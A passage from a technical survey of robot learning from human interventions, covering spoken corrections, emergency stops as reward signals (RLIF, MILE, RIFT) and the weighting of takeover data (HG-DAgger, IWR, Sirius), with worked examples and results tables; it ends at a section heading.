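The team collected 30 successful episodes with corrections for each of eight tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios. Training the model to predict the operators' phrases raised average success from 40% to 63%. Training it on the accompanying movements as well raised success to only 49%. Those movements came from the model itself, and some were so small that the robot learned to hover after grasping the lid. One task got worse with phrase-only training. The robot would grasp a packet of oatmeal and then keep choosing "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common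 in the corrections.

Belkhale and colleagues also corrected RT-2, a similar model without motion phrases, by driving the robot with virtual-reality controllers. After training on 30 such episodes per task, its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. They suspect that the human movements were too unlike the model's earlier data. This result doesn't show that takeovers make poor training data in general, because the two models started from different performance levels and each had only one round of corrections. Training on takeovers also worked well in *I3L*.

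In YAY Robot and RT-H, the operator has to use a phrase that the low-level policy understands. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) lets people speak more freely. Someone can say "that's not trash" about a bowl while the robot is clearing a table, and the high-level policy, a vision-language model, turns this into an instruction to put the bowl back. The high-level policy chooses a new step every second and also as soon as someone speaks.

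Hi Robot learned to respond to spoken corrections from synthetic remarks rather than logged corrections. The team cut demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and had a large vision-language model generate remarks that could have led to each one. For "pick up KitKat", the remark might be "Can you get me something sweet?" A version trained without the synthetic remarks ignored clarifications and put forbidden ingredients into sandwiches.

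An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged whether each chosen step fitted the request and the scene. Across three kinds of task, with 20 trials per task and system, Hi Robot's accuracy averaged more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's in the same role. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the gap is weak evidence of how current general-purpose models would compare. The low-level policy alone didn't react to remarks made partway through a task.

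When an expert typed the steps in place of Hi Robot's high-level policy, the low-level policy carried them out almost without fault. In YAY Robot, many attempts failed even when a person chose the phrases, and Shi, Hu and colleagues conclude that further progress requires a better low-level policy. The difficulty of the movements probably explains much of the difference. Putting dishes in a bin takes less precision than pushing a tape holder into a bag with about two millimetres to spare.

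### Learning to do without the coach

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) applies the idea to tasks the robot hasn't seen before. A person talks the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. The recorded instructions are then used to train a high-level policy, which instructs the robot in the person's place the next time.

A robot can also learn to work without step-by-step instructions. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoachSI*, using simulated kitchens and a vision-language model in place of the human coach. At the start of each action chunk, the coach picks the first unfinished step from a prepared list, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." The team keeps the successful runs, replaces each step instruction with the original task instruction and trains the policy on the result. This teaches the policy to continue to the next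 step when given only the overall task.

| Policy, tested on 18 tasks with several steps | Success |
|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% |
| Before training, with the coach giving steps during the test | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes with the step phrases left in | 51.7% |
| Trained on coached successes with the task instruction restored | 59.3% |

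The coach behind the 59.3% result could read object positions from the simulator. With a coach that saw only camera images, the result was 56.8%. Keeping the coach on during the test lowered success because it also redirected attempts that the policy would have completed alone. A person who corrects too readily could also lower success this way.

Restoring the original instruction is safe only if the robot completed the original task, so the team checked for success first. The bowl session would fail that check because the operator changed the task partway through.

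### Recording the reason for a correction

A phrase such as "move left" leaves the reason for a correction as unclear as a takeover does. In the method of Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, the operator takes over, fixes the problem and then describes the correction in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model uses the description and the recording to write a short program that scores possible movements:

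cost = gate · (correction + λ · task)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, the task term measures how much of the task remains, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the operator's description is "keep the bowl level when lowering it". The gate might open within 20 cm of the table. The correction term could be the tilt in degrees, and the task term the remaining distance in centimetres, weighted by λ = 0.5. An action chunk that tilts the bowl by 12 degrees and ends 4 cm from the table then scores 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 14. One that tilts it by 2 degrees and ends 8 cm away scores 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. The software samples several chunks from the unchanged VLA, predicts where each would move the objects and carries out the one with the lowest score.

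The software steers only when the fault exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold to the lowest fault value measured while the gate was open just before the takeover. If that stretch of the recording begins before anything went wrong, the threshold will be too low and the robot will steer unnecessarily. The software also checks each program against the recording. The fault has to be larger before the takeover than during the correction, and it has to cross the threshold at least once before the takeover. Because of how the threshold is set, the second check mainly catches programs whose gate never opens.

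On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it reached 84% success after eight corrections. Retraining the VLA on the operators' movements led to only 28% success, with at least ten corrections.

To test transfer, the team wrote a program from a single correction about hitting a coffee machine's steam handle. They then drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the program detected and prevented the collision every time. The robot was heading for a collision in every trial, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The simulated tests also used the simulator's own physics to predict the result of each chunk, an advantage no real robot has. Bahety and colleagues note that the programs deal with positions and shapes but not with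 forces, so they can't enforce a correction like "don't squeeze so hard".

### When the right phrase doesn't help

Tao and colleagues also measured how much a single correct phrase helps a stuck robot. In 500 simulated situations where a policy had made no progress for 320 steps, they replaced the task instruction with the correct next step. The policy then completed that step 4.6 times as often, and they conclude that it had the skill and lacked only the next step. But the success rate rose by only 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%, so most attempts still failed within the next 320 steps. The policies could do most of the individual skills from ordinary starting positions, so part of the problem may be the mid-task positions that also make instruction switching fail. Naming the wrong step made success less likely than leaving the instruction unchanged.

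Advice about how to move can fail in the same way. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested corrections such as "Lower the gripper further down before closing it", which a model wrote after examining a failed attempt. People who checked 50 of these corrections found that the robot could have carried out all 50 and that 44 named the cause of the failure. Even so, the corrections helped less than letting the robot try again, and their timing didn't explain the shortfall.

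One remedy is to train the low-level policy on more detailed language. In *FineVLA* (2026), policies trained on fine-grained descriptions of the movement did 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points better on simulated tasks than policies trained only on descriptions of the goal. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a low-level policy trained to accept several kinds of command. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) does not rely on the policy to understand language. A person watches a video of the failure and states the direction, size and timing of a small shift. The software applies the shift for a fraction of a second (0.2 and 0.5 seconds in two examples), and the policy carries out the rest of the task. This helps only if the policy can finish the task from the new position.

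A phrase can also be wrong or vague. Belkhale and colleagues labelled movements automatically partly because people often misjudged the arm's direction from the camera's angle. An operator facing the robot could say "left" when the arm should move to the robot's right, and the log would then record the wrong direction as correct. "A bit" doesn't specify a distance, so the policy determines how far the arm moves. If the arm overshoots, the operator has to correct it again, and this can take longer than a takeover.

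Finally, a new phrase changes the robot's actions only after a delay. π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 actions before it predicts again, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on a robot that performs 50 actions a second. It can also work from a generated picture of the next goal. A new phrase triggers a new picture, but the robot doesn't wait for it, so the policy may briefly follow the new words and the old picture. The delay can be longer in systems that plan in whole actions such as "approach" or "hand over". *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a mobile robot in which new speech makes the planner replace the remaining actions in the plan. If software replaces only the remaining actions, the current one runs to its end, and "not that one" may come too late to stop the robot from picking up the wrong cup.

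## What the decision to intervene tells the learner

An operator who says "move left a bit" has first decided that the arm needs correcting. The learner can use that decision as a signal, separate from the instruction itself, and can also use the decision not to intervene. Both are easy to record, because the software only has to note at each time step whether the operator intervened. They can be useful even when the operator's movements are clumsy. Some methods that learn from this record also imitate what the operator did during a takeover, which is a separate source of information.

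### A stop as a choice between two futures

While the arm carries the bowl, the operator can stop it or let it continue. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat this as a choice between two courses of events. If the operator does nothing, the arm completes the movement it has planned. If the operator presses the button, the arm stays where it is for the rest of the available time. The robot doesn't know how much reward the operator attaches to each outcome, but it assumes that the operator is more likely to choose the better one:

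P(stop) = exp(β · r(stopped)) / [exp(β · r(stopped)) + exp(β · r(continued))]

Here r is the total reward of each course of events, and β describes how reliably the operator picks the better one. At β = 0 the operator presses the button at random, and when β is very large the operator almost never makes the wrong choice.

Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, continuing is equally likely to be worth −2 or +1 to the operator. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases, and β is 1.

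| | If continuing is bad | If continuing is good |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the operator stops the arm | 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 | 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27 |
| Chance that the operator does nothing | 0.12 | 0.73 |

After a stop, the probability that continuing was bad rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. If the operator does nothing, it falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or about 0.14. With β = 3, these probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.003, because a more reliable operator provides stronger evidence.

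Silence is strong evidence in this example only because the calculation assumes that the operator is watching. If the operator looks away half the time, silence lowers the probability only to 0.39, while a stop still raises it to 0.77. Counting every time step as a separate decision overstates the evidence from silence even more. Five silent steps, which last a quarter of a second at 20 steps a second, would lower the probability to about 0.0001, although nobody can make five decisions in that time. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may be wrong about which options a person was choosing between, and that a wrong model of the person can leave the robot with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

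The robot updates its estimate of the reward, so one stop can affect its behaviour in other situations. If the operator stops the arm as it swings over a glass, the robot can infer that it should keep away from glasses in general. How well this works depends on which explanations for the stop the robot considers. A robot that can distinguish only "shelf" from "table" would conclude from the stop in the bowl session that bowls don't belong on shelves.

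An operator who stops the arm has usually also decided against steering it or speaking to it. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of intervention a meta-choice and apply the same formula to it, so the operator is more likely to choose a kind of intervention the better the behaviour it leads to. If the operator could easily have steered the bowl to a good place but stopped the arm instead, holding still was presumably better than any correction the operator had in mind, although the operator may also have chosen to stop the arm just because the pause button was closer.

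### A boundary around good-enough behaviour

Comparing every possible reward function usually takes too much computation. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method for learning only the boundary between behaviour the operator accepts and behaviour the operator doesn't. EIL assumes that some set of actions in some states is good enough for the operator, that the operator never intervenes while the robot stays within that set, and that the operator takes over as soon as the robot leaves it.

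EIL gives every action in every state a score Q(s, a). In this method Q is a cost, so the robot picks the action with the lowest score. The record of interventions then sets limits on the scores:

Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that the operator let pass

Q(s, a) > B for the steps just before an intervention

The threshold B can be any fixed number, and Spencer and colleagues use 0. Training penalises a score on the wrong side of the threshold by its distance from the threshold. If the operator let a step pass and its score is 0.4, the penalty is 0.4. If a step just before an intervention scores −0.3, the penalty is 0.3. Scores on the correct side incur no penalty, so the method doesn't rank acceptable actions against each other. A further condition requires the operator's action during the takeover to score lower than the alternatives.

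Someone has to decide how many steps count as "just before" an intervention. The team's robot was a one-tenth-scale model car that planned 15 steps ahead. They marked the last 15 steps before each intervention as bad, because the car had usually been heading for trouble that long. This choice matters because EIL's Q, unlike the critics described earlier, doesn't use the value of the next state. It is a weighted sum of features of the planned path, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

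The paper proves that stops alone can be enough to learn from. After N rounds of driving and retraining, at least one of the policies produced has an average penalty, in the states it visits itself, of at most

(penalty of the best single choice of weights in hindsight) + (average regret)

The regret is how much worse the method did over the rounds than that best choice, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The result is useful only if some choice of weights can separate the good steps from the bad ones. HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, has no such guarantee and learns only from what people do during takeovers. It can learn to recover well but still keep getting into situations where it needs to recover.

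In a test with a human supervisor, the car had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything.

| | Steps driven by the person before the car stopped colliding | Steps in total | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Still colliding after 1,680 | Still colliding after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Person driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

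HG-DAgger needed less human driving than EIL, but its final policy wove from side to side. Its training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, whereas EIL also learned from the smooth stretches when nobody intervened. Spencer and colleagues told the supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible and left the study of less consistent supervisors for later work.

They also varied the supervisor's strictness in simulation, and the car learned fastest at intermediate levels. A very strict supervisor did most of the driving, so the car saw few of the situations its own mistakes would have led to. A very lenient one hardly ever intervened, so the car got neither corrections nor examples.

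### Interventions as negative rewards

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns the same record into a reward. The last step before an intervention gets −1 and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that incurs the fewest penalties, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task.

The critic passes this penalty back to earlier steps, so no one has to decide how many of them were bad. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that makes an intervention certain five steps later has a value of −0.9⁴, or about −0.66, because the penalty falls on the step just before the intervention. If another action in the same state avoids intervention altogether, its value is 0 and the policy learns to prefer it.

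Luo and colleagues allow for a supervisor with good judgement and poor motor skills. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that imitates this learns to brake hard, while a car that tries to avoid interventions learns to stay out of such situations. In their model, the supervisor judges actions by one value function, Q_ref, but drives according to a separate and possibly much worse policy:

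P(intervene) = p if Q_ref(s, supervisor's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ

P(intervene) = 1 − p otherwise

With p = 0.95, the supervisor nearly always intervenes when the robot's action is worse by more than δ, and makes the wrong decision one time in twenty.

Under this model, the paper bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. The bound for RLIF is the smaller of two shortfalls, that of a policy following the supervisor's judgement and that of the supervisor's own driving, plus a term δε / (1 − γ), where ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the supervisor's. The bound for DAgger is the shortfall of the supervisor's driving plus the same term. Suppose the best policy is worth 1, a policy following the supervisor's judgement 0.95, and the supervisor's own driving 0.6. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the extra term is 0.05,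 so the bound is 0.10 for RLIF and 0.45 for DAgger.

The simulated experiments used programs as supervisors. The table shows the results with the least skilled ones, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Task (supervisor's own score) | RLIF, interventions based on Q_ref | RLIF, interventions at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand (about 10) | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
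| Walking on two legs (about 20) | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping on one leg (about 15) | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

The supervisors' timing matters, and RLIF can far outperform the supervisor it learns from. But the comparison with HG-DAgger changes both the learning method and the rule for intervening. HG-DAgger's supervisors intervened when the robot's action differed from their own, without the benefit of Q_ref. When both methods received interventions at random times, their averages over three levels of supervisor were almost equal on the pen (35.1 for RLIF and 37.7 for HG-DAgger) and on walking (67.1 and 67.4). RLIF was clearly ahead only on hopping (90.9 and 51.3).

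Poor judgement about when to intervene also lowers the result. With the weakest supervisor on the walking task, RLIF scored 102.9 when Q_ref came from excellent data, 66.8 when it came from a mediocre policy and 33.6 when it came from a poor one. RLIF therefore needs a supervisor who judges well when to intervene, even if they aren't skilled at controlling the robot.

On a real arm, a person intervened with a 3D mouse whenever the policy seemed to be doing badly. The arm learned to push a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance, succeeding in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds. Training for both tasks started from five imperfect demonstrations.

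### Predicting whether the operator will step in

RLIF gives every silent step the same reward of 0, whether the robot's action was excellent or barely tolerable. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to get more out of silence by modelling why people intervene. They argue that an operator compares what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over only if the difference is worth the effort:

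P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, expected robot action) − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. This is called a probit model. The effort of intervening is c, and the second Q-value is an average over the actions the operator thinks the robot might take, because the operator doesn't know its next action in advance.

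Suppose the bowl is drifting towards a glass and the operator expects the robot to knock the glass over. That action is worth 0, the operator's own action would be worth 3, and c is 1. The probability of an intervention is then Φ(3 − 0 − 1), or 98%. If the glass were a plastic cup and the robot's expected action were worth 2, the probability would be Φ(0), or 50%. It would also be 50% for the glass if the operator had to cross the room to reach the controls and c were 3, so that operator's failure to intervene is weak evidence that the robot is doing well.

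Korkmaz and Bıyık don't need to know the Q-values. They assume that the operator chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), so differences between Q-values equal differences between log-probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s)

One method uses the policy being trained as π and trains a second network to represent what the operator expects from the robot. Together, the two networks predict the probability that the operator will intervene at each step. If they predict a 98% chance of intervention and the operator does nothing, the training loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If they predict 50%, the loss is about 0.7. Training can lower the loss by making the action the operator expects from the robot more probable under the policy, so when the operator doesn't intervene, training raises the probability of what the robot was doing. A second loss, with equal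 weight, trains the policy to imitate the actions from takeovers.

MILE did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks with 15 episodes of data each. But the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula, which favours MILE. A real person intervened in the test on a real arm, which had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The policy couldn't do the task at first, but reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each. The imitation methods barely improved, and RLIF wasn't part of that test.

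Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the arm, and these people controlled it about 30 to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This supports the model, but the rule is easy to beat. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand, at values from 3 to 150 depending on the task, so it doesn't measure anyone's effort.

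| Method | How it treats an intervention | How it treats silence | What it assumes about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | The preceding steps cost more than B | The step costs at most B | Steps in exactly when behaviour stops being good enough |
| RLIF | The preceding step gets −1 | The step gets 0 | Intervenes more often when the robot's action is worse |
| MILE | The operator's action was much better than what they expected from the robot | The difference wasn't worth the effort | Predicts the robot accurately and weighs the cost of intervening |

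All three models use only the current state and action, whereas *Q-OIL* (2026) found that real operators tend to intervene after progress has stalled or reversed. MILE's operators first watched three runs of the initial policy, but the policy keeps changing during training, so their expectations may become outdated.

### The lander that never lands

If a supervisor intervenes at every kind of mistake, a robot that avoids interventions must be doing the task well. But many supervisors stop a robot that is about to break something and tolerate one that is slow or achieves nothing.

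Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give an example of this in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, using Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to set down gently on a landing pad. A program stopped the craft whenever it was descending too fast close to the ground. After training with RLIF, the craft avoided stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. The way it avoided landing varied between training runs.

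Their explanation is geometric. Any policy can be described by the share of time it spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These descriptions form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two possible behaviours is also possible. The expected number of interventions is a linear function on this set, so its minimum lies on a face of the set. That face can be a corner, an edge or something larger, depending on the supervisor.

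Suppose the arm can do only three things: set the bowl on the table, knock over a glass or hover above the table. If the operator stops the arm only when it is about to hit a glass, a policy that never moves to hit one has zero stops, however it divides its attempts between setting the bowl down and hovering. The success rate of these policies ranges from 100% for always setting the bowl down to 0% for always hovering, but their records of interventions are identical. If the operator also stops the arm when it hovers, only the policy that always sets the bowl down has zero stops.

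The informativeness of a supervisor's interventions can be defined by how much task performance varies among the policies that incur the fewest possible interventions. If the best and worst of these policies differ by at most ε, any of them will do, and the interventions are highly informative. If the gap is large, the learner needs another way to choose among them.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that whichever policy a method picks from the face, another policy on the face would have been better for some task. To prove this, they find an action that the two policies take with different frequencies and define a task that rewards the frequency the method didn't choose. RLIF's choice comes from its underlying algorithm, which gives a bonus for varied actions. Among policies with equally few interventions, this bonus favours the most random one, and random behaviour rarely succeeds at tasks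 such as landing a spacecraft.

One solution is to keep a reward for the task. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa did this in *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), where emergency stops only had to keep the learner from wasting time in hopeless states. They accepted a slightly worse final policy in return for needing far less data. *Res-HIL* (2026) also combines a task reward with interventions, on a robot hand. It lowers the reward for the steps leading up to an intervention by λρⁱ, where i is 0 for the last step before the intervention and increases by one for each earlier step. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the last step loses 0.1, the one before it 0.05, and the one before that 0.025. These penalties are small compared with the reward for success, and a cap on their sum keeps them from outweighing it in an episode with many interventions.

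### Staying close to an earlier policy

Often there is no task reward, but there is a policy that can already do the task some of the time, for example one trained on demonstrations. Pronovost and colleagues use this prior policy, π₀, to choose among the behaviours that avoid interventions. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), charges the new policy for each intervention and for departing from the prior:

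objective per step = −φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor stops the robot, and ω sets the price of departing from the prior. The KL divergence measures the difference between the two policies' choices in a state:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of [ln π(a | s) − ln π₀(a | s)] over the actions π chooses

The average of −ln π(a | s) is the entropy H(π), or variety, of the policy's actions. Substituting it gives

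objective per step = the average of [−φ(s, a) + ω · ln π₀(a | s)] + ω · H(π)

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a bonus for variety and a new reward, −φ + ω · ln π₀. The prior term lowers the reward by 0.7ω for an action with a prior probability of 1/2, and by 6.9ω for one with a prior probability of 1/1000. When ω is 0, the prior has no effect and RIFT becomes RLIF.

For a single decision, the best policy has a simple form:

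π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a) / ω)

Suppose the prior sets the bowl down half the time and the operator is certain to stop an arm that is about to hit a glass:

| | Set down | Hit a glass | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| RLIF | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| RIFT, ω = 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.286 |
| RIFT, ω = 1 | 0.617 | 0.136 | 0.247 |

RLIF learns to avoid the glass, but nothing in its training favours setting the bowl down over hovering. With a small ω, RIFT removes the behaviour that leads to stops and keeps the prior's preferences among the remaining behaviours, but with a large ω it also keeps some of the bad behaviour. A weakness of RIFT in this example is that it hovers, because the prior sometimes hovers and the operator never objects.

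Over many steps, the learner replaces −φ in this formula with a value that includes later interventions. It needs only the prior's action probabilities, so the prior can come from demonstrations, simulation or hand-written rules. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as ω approaches 0, the policy approaches the point on the face that departs least from the prior. For any ω above 0, the best policy for this objective leads to fewer interventions than the prior, unless the prior already leads to the fewest possible. They don't prove that this policy does the task better, and it might not if the supervisor stops the wrong actions.

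When a stop ends an episode, RIFT adds the estimated value of the next state to the penalty, as if the episode had continued. The natural choice would be to tell the learning algorithm that nothing comes afterwards, but then the robot also loses everything it could have earned later. In one test of that choice, the team set the penalty for stops to zero, which should have kept the policy like the prior. The policy learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed.

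### Less informative stops

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT and RLIF on the lander and on two simulated walking or running robots. Their supervisor was a program that had access to the best policy and stopped the robot when its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. On the lander, they used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 to represent high, medium and low informativeness, since a supervisor with a higher threshold reacts only to larger mistakes.

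With a prior that landed about half the time, RLIF needed highly informative stops to do well, while RIFT also improved with less informative ones. RIFT's lead was largest when the stops were least informative and the prior was good. On the running robot, RLIF learned to bounce while moving slowly forward, and RIFT ran faster.

Stops also become less informative when they are late or mistaken. The table shows how often the lander succeeded afterwards, with nobody stopping it.

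| Quality of the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 80% of the steps that warrant a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| A mistaken stop in about 80% of otherwise good landings | 47% | 92% |
| A mistaken stop in about 99% of them | 59% | 61% |

Most of the RLIF figures are uncertain by 15 to 25 percentage points, so small differences between them mean little. The methods differ clearly in every row except the last. Missed stops do little harm to RIFT because they only reduce the average penalty. Mistaken stops are worse because they also end the episode early, so the learner never sees what would have come next.

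The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLIF as Luo and colleagues used it, because the version here is RIFT with ω set to 0, which learns from stops alone. The arm that learned to insert a peg also had demonstrations and the operator's takeovers in its data, and these may have helped keep it on task.

RIFT doesn't need careful tuning, since values of ω across one or two orders of magnitude gave nearly the best results. It can also learn behavior that neither the expert nor its prior showed. When the program stopped the lander even for descents as fast as an expert's, RIFT learned to approach more slowly and, if the first attempt failed, to circle back and try again.

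The prior has to contain information that the stops don't. With a prior that acts completely at random, RIFT reduces to RLIF. The team also built a prior by training a policy only to avoid stops. It landed nearly half the time, about as often as some of the useful priors, but RIFT couldn't improve it. Even a good prior doesn't help when it makes a mistake that the supervisor doesn't stop. When the program stopped the lander only for problems with its horizontal movement, some of the landers trained with RIFT crashed into the ground.

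These experiments used simulated supervisors instead of people. The supervisors could be late, lenient or careless, but their deliberate stops were always about something the craft was doing. A human operator might stop an arm because the shelf is full, without objecting to how it carries the bowl. RIFT would treat that stop as evidence that the arm was carrying the bowl badly, and the prior would only limit how much the arm unlearns.

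## Learning from the corrections made during a takeover

A takeover also leaves a recording of what the operator did. In the bowl session, it shows how to lower a bowl between two glasses from a position the arm reached by itself. It may also show the operator overshooting to the left, hesitating and steering back. A learner that copies the whole recording will copy this detour, but ignoring the recording would discard the best information about the hardest part of the task. Researchers have tried several ways to decide how much the learner should rely on the operator's actions, and the newer methods generally rely on them less.

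### Copying the operator

HG-DAgger treats all of the operator's actions as correct. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed it because the original DAgger suits human teachers badly. While DAgger collects data, a weighted coin toss at each time step decides whether the robot executes the expert's or the learner's action. When the robot is a car, steering that works only some of the time makes it feel sluggish, and the driver may overcorrect. If the car never executes the expert's actions, the expert can't feel their effect at all.

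With HG-DAgger, the person has full control from the start of a takeover until they hand control back, and the software discards the robot's own steps. The next policy learns by behavioural cloning from the initial demonstrations and all the corrections so far.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on the task of weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road, both in simulation and with a real car and simulated obstacles. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 expert actions and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned to stay on the road and avoid collisions faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, and the team suspects this was because the expert's steering got worse as the learner took control more often.

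The team also used the takeovers to estimate where the finished policy would be unreliable. Their policy consisted of several networks, and they measured how much the networks' outputs differed at the moment of each takeover. They set a threshold at the average difference over the last quarter of takeovers, and suggest that a more cautious controller could take over from the policy whenever the outputs differ by more than that.

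### Weighting the steps of an episode

Many steering angles keep a car on the road, so small errors matter little in driving, but a small error can stop a robot from pushing a pod into a coffee machine. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) call the parts of a task that require such precision bottlenecks. Operators tend to take over as the robot enters a bottleneck and let go once it is through, so the timing of a takeover shows where the bottleneck is and the correction shows how to get through it.

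Mandlekar and colleagues argue against discarding the robot's own steps, because a policy trained without them may change its behaviour throughout the task and fail in new places where nobody has corrected it. Keeping them encourages the policy to return to the states for which it has corrections.

Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), treats the intervention signal as an implicit reward. It assumes that the operator is shaping q, the mixture of behaviour in the recordings, to maximise

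(average of ln R over q) − KL(q ‖ the current policy's behaviour)

R is the total reward of an episode. The operator raises the first term by taking over where the robot would fail, and keeps the second small by not intervening elsewhere. The learner then imitates q. Nobody has to measure R, because the operator's decision to take over is used in its place. In practice, IWR fills half of each training batch with human steps and half with robot steps, however rare the human steps are.

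The team tested IWR on a simulated arm that threaded a rod through a ring or loaded a coffee machine. Remote operators watched a video stream and steered the arm by moving a smartphone. All methods that used additional data received about the same number of new human-controlled steps.

| Training data and method | Threading (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
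| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, weighted equally | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These figures use the best version of the policy saved during each training run, which makes every method look better. IWR also reached 87.3% on threading when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, so its lead on that task didn't depend on better corrections.

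But IWR also imitates the mistakes that led to the takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove these in a system called Sirius. It divides the data into four classes and gives each a target share:

- Corrections make up 50%.
- The 15 steps before each takeover make up 0%.
- Demonstrations keep the share they already have.
- The robot's other steps make up the rest.

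Each step's weight is its class's target share divided by its actual share, and training minimises −weight · ln π(a | s).

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the data contains no demonstrations. The robot controls itself for seven steps, the operator corrects it for two, and the robot completes the last step. Because the episode is so short, only the two steps just before the takeover count as suspect.

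| Steps | Who is driving | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Robot | 0 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 6–7 | Robot, just before the takeover | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 8–9 | Operator | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | Robot | 0 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Ordinary behavioural cloning gives every step a weight of 1. In Sirius, corrections make up 20% of this episode but should count for 50% of the total weight, so each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The robot's six acceptable steps make up 60% of the episode and share the other 50%, so each gets 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If demonstrations made up 30% of a larger data set, they would keep 30% of the total weight, leaving 20% for the robot's acceptable steps. IWR puts demonstrations in the same class as the robot's steps, so the demonstrations' influence shrinks as corrections gain weight.

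Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react. In their tests, performance peaked when corrections had a 50% share. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves too little variety. Sirius improved success over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. The real-robot results come from one training run per method, 32 trials each, and one operator per task.

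The team also limited the memory to 500 episodes, although one simulated task had produced more than 3,000. Discarding first the episodes with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. No other discarding rule matched this, which supports the idea that corrections are unusually informative.

Sirius also handles takeovers that weren't caused by a robot error more mildly than RLIF does. If the operator takes over because the shelf is full, Sirius loses 15 good steps of training data, whereas RLIF would penalise the step before the intervention. But Sirius gives every step of a correction the same weight, so the operator's overshoot counts as much as the successful descent.

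### Letting a reward judge the corrections

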